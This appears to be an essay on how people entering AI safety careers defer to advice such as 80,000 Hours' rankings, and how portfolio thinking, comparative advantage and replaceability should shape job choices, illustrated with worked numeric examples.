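Surveys confirm that advice has a lot of influence. In the 2022 user survey by 80,000 Hours, 61 per cent of respondents named 80,000 Hours as the EA-related resource that had most influenced their careers. Because the survey covered only its users, this can't be taken as the share for AI safety as a whole. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, surveyed about 200 people it had chosen to invite, most of them involved or interested in work on the long-term future.

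*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes this survey and a similar one from 2023, in which people listed the four most important influences on their careers without prompting. It concludes that earlier programmes had large and predictable effects on people who now work in AI safety. Its author works on the Coefficient team that ran the surveys, and the team was partly evaluating its own grants.

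We can't tell from these results how many people deferred. Someone who read an 80,000 Hours article and found its reasons convincing would give the same answer as someone who only looked at the ranking. It would be more revealing to ask people what they would do if 80,000 Hours stopped recommending their path, and what they think is the best argument against that path.

### Why deferring can be sensible

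Benson-Tilsen thinks people cannot stop deferring altogether, because nobody can investigate more than a few of the questions they face. In *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), he calls it dignified to defer on most of them. Someone checking a ranking of world problems from scratch would have to form their own view on AI, pandemics, war and factory farming, and specialists will usually know more about each. How far to trust them depends on the field. A commenter on *Dangers of deference* suggested deferring by default where 10,000 experts are 95 per cent certain, and looking at the evidence oneself where there are only 100 experts and they are 60 per cent certain. The commenter thought many areas of AI safety lacked a consensus.

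Insularity has practical advantages too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his new team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knows is much easier. This saves time, but it also rewards people for getting to know the right group.

Benson-Tilsen recommends that people say when they are deferring, name their source and give their own view separately. This would stop the cascade described earlier while still letting people defer, because each person's own findings would add to the shared evidence. If the third person says that they chose AI policy because of the first two, but that their own research favoured pandemic prevention, the fourth can count two findings for AI policy and one for pandemic prevention.

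Asking people for their reasons takes time. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that wrong cascades return if asking takes even a little effort, because eventually it is easier to copy the last person than to ask why they chose as they did. People may also not realise that they are deferring. Benson-Tilsen had mentored many newcomers to AI safety and watched them go round workshops asking established experts what to work on. He never found a way to make them see that they were "downloading a consensus".

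A community can also let some members explore while others defer. Suppose that 21 of the hundred people choose purely on their own research, and the other 79 follow the majority of the 21. That majority is right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent when everyone chooses in turn. Each explorer is right only two times in three, so the explorers do worse than the people who follow them. The 79 also need to know who the explorers are, and the explorers must have done separate research. If all 21 have read the same 80,000 Hours article, their choices together may be little more informative than one person's.

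## Portfolio thinking and comparative advantage

The 21 explorers in the last example accept worse odds for themselves so that the other 79 can choose well. A group can gain when some members do something that looks second best for them, and advice that treats each reader separately does not account for this. In *Doing good together*, 80,000 Hours calls the usual method the single-player approach, in which a person predicts what everyone else will do, holds it fixed and picks the best remaining opportunity. The portfolio approach treats the community more like a single agent deciding where to place many people.

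Someone using the portfolio approach first lists every opportunity good enough to deserve somebody's time, then works out how people should ideally divide among them. They then look for the choice they could make that would bring the actual division closer to the ideal over the coming years. 80,000 Hours admits that these steps are often difficult and that many worthwhile swaps will never happen.

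### A rough split across problems

80,000 Hours has guessed at the ideal split of people across problem areas. Even if everyone agreed on priorities, it would put only about 40 per cent of people in the most effective area. Another 23 per cent would go to the next one or two areas, 12 per cent to research on which problems deserve priority, 15 per cent to neglected areas that might one day become the top priority, and 10 per cent to areas with a high chance of success.

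Diminishing returns are one reason not to put everyone in the top area. Another is that information is worth more to a community than to an individual, since thousands of people can act on what one of them discovers. A third is that visible successes improve the community's reputation, and 80,000 Hours thinks they are easiest to get in global health and factory farming.

It warns that each figure could easily move by ten points or more. In a community of 3,000 people, the 10 per cent share is 300 people, and a ten-point change could make it anything from none to 600. The split could help someone notice that an area has almost nobody in it, but not judge whether an area with 250 people needs more. The split is also based on the assumption that every area has room for similar numbers. If returns fall unusually fast in the top area, for instance because newcomers need supervisors, its share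 should be smaller than 40 per cent.

### Carlie and Dave

The same reasoning applies to individual jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives the example of Carlie, who would add 2 units of good in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave, who would add 1 in research or 4 in outreach. If outreach has room for both, they should both do it, for a total of 11 units.

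Now suppose that each role needs one person and a second person adds nothing. With Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, the total is 7 + 1 = 8. The reverse gives 2 + 4 = 6. So Dave should do research, even though he is better at outreach and Carlie is better than he is at research. Moving Carlie from outreach to research would reduce her output by 5 units, while moving Dave would reduce his by only 3.

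Dave's comparative advantage is research, the job in which he adds the most given the others' best alternatives. But his personal fit, meaning how productive he would be compared with others likely to take the job, is better in outreach. He is 57 per cent as productive as Carlie in outreach and 50 per cent as productive in research.

If Dave instead takes the outreach job whatever Carlie does, she would add nothing as a second outreach worker, so she should do research and add 2. The only change is in Dave's responsiveness, which is how much he changes his plans in reaction to hers. Her skills and the community's needs are the same. 80,000 Hours thinks responsiveness depends on how well information about the community's needs spreads, whether people act on it, and how much they agree about what is best.

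Carlie would usually have to guess whether Dave will move. If she plans on outreach and he leaves that job to her, the total is 8, but if he is already in the job and stays, the total is only the 4 he contributes. If she does research, the total is 6 either way. She should therefore plan on outreach only if she thinks Dave is more likely than not to move.

The answer also depends on what is scarce. The example limits the number of posts. If the community instead needs a fixed amount of research, say 2 units, Carlie should do it, because she can supply it alone by giving up 7 units of outreach, whereas two people like Dave would give up 8. An appendix to the article considers the case where research and outreach are useless without each other, so the total is their product. It still puts Carlie in outreach, by 7 to 6, but it assumes Dave would produce 3 units of outreach instead of 4. With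 the original 4, Carlie should do research, by 8 to 7. Even when everyone's abilities are known exactly, the best assignment can change with how the two kinds of work combine.

A reader of Melchin's *Comparative advantage in the talent market* (2018) argued that these effects matter only in small groups. In a large group, the 100th operations staff member adds about as much as the 101st, so each person can do whatever adds most at the current margin. 80,000 Hours is unsure, but accepts that comparative advantage may matter less in large populations. The objection looks right for big fields with up-to-date information. In the earlier example, the hundred people who chose in turn reached the best split without any portfolio thinking. But some parts of AI safety, such as grantmaking, are so small that one person's choice can noticeably change how much the next person would add.

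### What happens to the person who doesn't get the job

People sometimes turn down a job because somebody else would do it anyway. Suppose Amy would add 10 units in a job, Bob would add 8 if she declined, and Amy's next-best job is worth 4. On the simple view, taking the job adds only 10 − 8 = 2, which is less than 4, so she should decline.

But Bob can still do useful work elsewhere if Amy takes the job. If he would add 5 units there, the two of them produce 10 + 5 = 15 when she accepts and 8 + 4 = 12 when she declines. The value to the community of her accepting is therefore what she produces in the job, minus what Bob would have produced in it, plus what he produces elsewhere, or 10 − 8 + 5 = 7. This is more than the 4 units Amy would produce elsewhere. If Bob's next-best job were worth only 1, accepting would be worth 3 and she should decline. She can ignore his alternative if he doesn't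 share her aims and would do nothing she considers useful.

In *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, Todd (2017) apologised for 80,000 Hours' loose early talk about replaceability, which had steered people away from working at charities. He had seen someone turn down a job because they thought they were replaceable, and another person then had to leave a similarly important job to fill it. If Amy takes a job that Bob would otherwise have taken, Bob can take a different job, which may free a third person, and so on. Todd thought this chain would end either in a job that would have stayed empty or in the best opportunity nobody else would have taken, so Amy adds one useful worker somewhere even if she is fully replaceable.

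That conclusion fit the community Todd was describing, where donors had money waiting and charities could raise more to hire anyone good enough. It is less reassuring for junior AI safety researchers in 2026. When a shortage of supervisors limits the number of posts, the chain can end with someone who finds no post. The community then gains only from better matches along the chain and from whatever that last person does outside the field.

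How replaceable Amy is also depends on how ability is distributed among applicants. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated applicant pools of different sizes. If ability follows a bell curve, as height roughly does, the gap between the best and second-best applicants shrinks as the pool grows, levelling out at about 0.3 standard deviations. If a few people are far better than everyone else, as with academic citations, the gap can grow, because a larger pool is more likely to include someone exceptional. Even with hundreds of applicants, then, the person hired may be hard to replace.

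80,000 Hours did not know which pattern fits the jobs it recommends, and mistakes in judging applicants narrow the gap under both. The gap is also smaller when there are more places. Even when a few people are far ahead, the tenth and eleventh applicants differed by only a twentieth as much as the top two. A fellowship that admits dozens of people probably loses little if the last person admitted goes elsewhere.

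### Applicants rarely know who else is applying

Portfolio thinking is easiest when two people know each other and are considering the same two jobs. In its early days, 80,000 Hours needed both a chief executive and money. Todd and another man, Matt, were each considering working there. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so Matt earned money elsewhere and became one of its largest early donors. Nobody can know how the reverse would have gone, but they at least had the relevant facts.

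In *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at*, West (2022) described some prospective employees of the Centre for Effective Altruism who thought they should stay in their current jobs because they were the best in the world at optimising their company's obscure database. West replied that the world may have more use for a middling graphic designer at an effective altruism organisation. He argued that people who aren't doing the hiring probably don't know who else is available, so they should apply and let the employer compare candidates. In his experience, the theory of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them.

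This is good advice about applications, and it helps even when Dave won't change his plans. Carlie had to avoid outreach because Dave already had the job. If the post is still open and the employer picks her, she adds 7 units even if Dave then does nothing, which is more than the 6 they would produce together with her in research. Applicants also learn about the competition. One of West's readers, a software engineer, had little success with EA engineering jobs but won small prizes in EA writing contests, and wondered whether writing was the better option.

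An employer compares candidates for its own vacancy and may not know what the losing candidate would do elsewhere. 80,000 Hours suggests asking hiring managers how good the other candidates are and what they would do if rejected. An applicant can also ask how large an annual donation the organisation would accept in place of their work. These questions don't help much in choosing between two long courses of training, because the people who will compete for the jobs they lead to haven't applied yet.

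### Comparative advantage changes as new people join

Another of Melchin's readers imagined a person, C, who is 75 per cent better than D at research and 50 per cent better at operations. Suppose C would add 7 units a year in research or 12 in operations, D would add 4 or 8, and there is one post of each kind. They produce 16 units a year with C in operations and D in research, and 15 the other way round, so C trains for operations.

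Then E joins, an operations specialist who would add 14 units. If C can no longer return to research, the best arrangement is E in operations and D in research, for a total of 18 units. If C had gone into research at the start, the total would be 21. C's choice gains one unit a year until E arrives and loses three a year afterwards, so over ten years it produces more in total only if E takes more than seven and a half years to arrive.

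80,000 Hours expects a growing community to increasingly resemble the general population, so it suggests leaning towards skills that are rare in that population and that one is good at compared with people in general. Another reader noted that the reported shortage had moved from web developers to AI strategy researchers and then to operations staff, and concluded instead that people with broad skills should stay flexible and fill whichever gap is most urgent. Flexibility makes sense for someone who can change roles within months, but someone starting several years of training needs to consider who else will have joined by the time they finish. The queue of fellowship graduates makes it risky to count on junior researchers being scarce.

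### Motivation and personal fit

Becoming an expert takes years, and people who don't love a subject may never do the work, so perhaps they should follow their own interests instead of trying to coordinate. Amber Dawn, commenting in 2024 on *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like*, argued that motivation and existing ties to an issue are a big part of personal fit, especially now that many typical EA jobs have too many applicants. Her example was a young person motivated by climate change who learns about AI risk but can't get excited about working on it.

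That is a good reason not to push people into work they dislike. But many people could come to love more than one kind of work. Someone who enjoys research and expects to enjoy operations or communications loses little by choosing between them based on what the community needs. This doesn't help people who can bear only one of the paths, because they have no real choice to coordinate.

### Swapping causes

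Melchin wanted people to work on causes they don't favour. In her example, Allison thinks animal suffering is the most important problem but has a doctorate in machine learning and a background in policy. Bettina thinks AI is vastly more important but is an economist who used to be a farm animal activist. Suppose each would do 10 units of work in the cause that fits her skills and 4 in the cause she prefers. If both follow their preferences, each cause gets 4 units. If they swap causes, each cause gets 10, so both women get more progress on the cause they prefer.

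One reader, who worked on biological risks because of comparative advantage despite thinking AI more important, expected such trades to be easier within broad areas than between them. People who think one cause is far more important than another will see little gain in moving to the less important one, however well it suits them. A guaranteed swap would still benefit Bettina, since she would get 10 units of AI work instead of 4. But if she cares only about AI, her own 10 units for animals are worth nothing to her, so she should move only if doing so raises the chance that Allison works on AI by more than 40 percentage points.

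Career swaps are also hard to reverse. Someone who gives up meat in return for another person's donations can start eating it again if the donations stop. But if Allison returns to animal welfare after five years, Bettina may have spent those years building skills that are little use in AI. Melchin herself thought direct swaps were probably impractical in most cases, and suggested finding a donor who would give to the cause the person was leaving. A reader asked what would happen if the donor changed their mind, and proposed that the new employer pay a higher salary from which the person could donate. Many effective altruists have changed their minds about causes, so Bettina might do even better by persuading Allison that AI matters more. AI would then get 14 units from the two of them.

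### Someone who could do research or operations

Suppose a woman in AI safety has done good technical research and has also run the hiring and finances of a small company. One organisation offers her a research job and another offers her a job as head of operations. She would add 10 units of output in research and 7 in operations, so if she looks only at her own output, she will choose research.

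To take the portfolio approach she needs to know who else would take each job, how well they would do it, and what they would do otherwise. Suppose the runner-up for the research post would add 9 units there or 2 outside the field, and that nobody else suitable wants the operations job. If she takes research, the total is her 10 plus the runner-up's 2. If she takes operations, it is her 7 plus the runner-up's 9. Each later row of the table changes one of these facts:

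| What she finds out | Total if she takes research | Total if she takes operations |
|---|---|---|
| The research runner-up is strong and operations has no other candidate | 12 | 16 |
| The research employer would leave the post empty without her | 12 | 9 |
| Another operations candidate is as good as she is, and would otherwise add 2 outside the field | 19 | 18 |
| The research runner-up could fill another post worth 8 that would otherwise stay empty | 18 | 16 |

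The shortages described earlier make the first row plausible if she would be one more junior researcher. If she could work unsupervised, the research employer is less likely to have a good substitute for her. She should also ask how many other hires depend on each post being filled.

She might also ask about research management. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that research managers seem particularly hard to find and don't need to be great researchers themselves. If the hiring managers can't tell her anything about the other candidates, she can't count on anyone responding to her choice. 80,000 Hours advises people in that position to default to the job where they would do the most good on their own, which for her is research.
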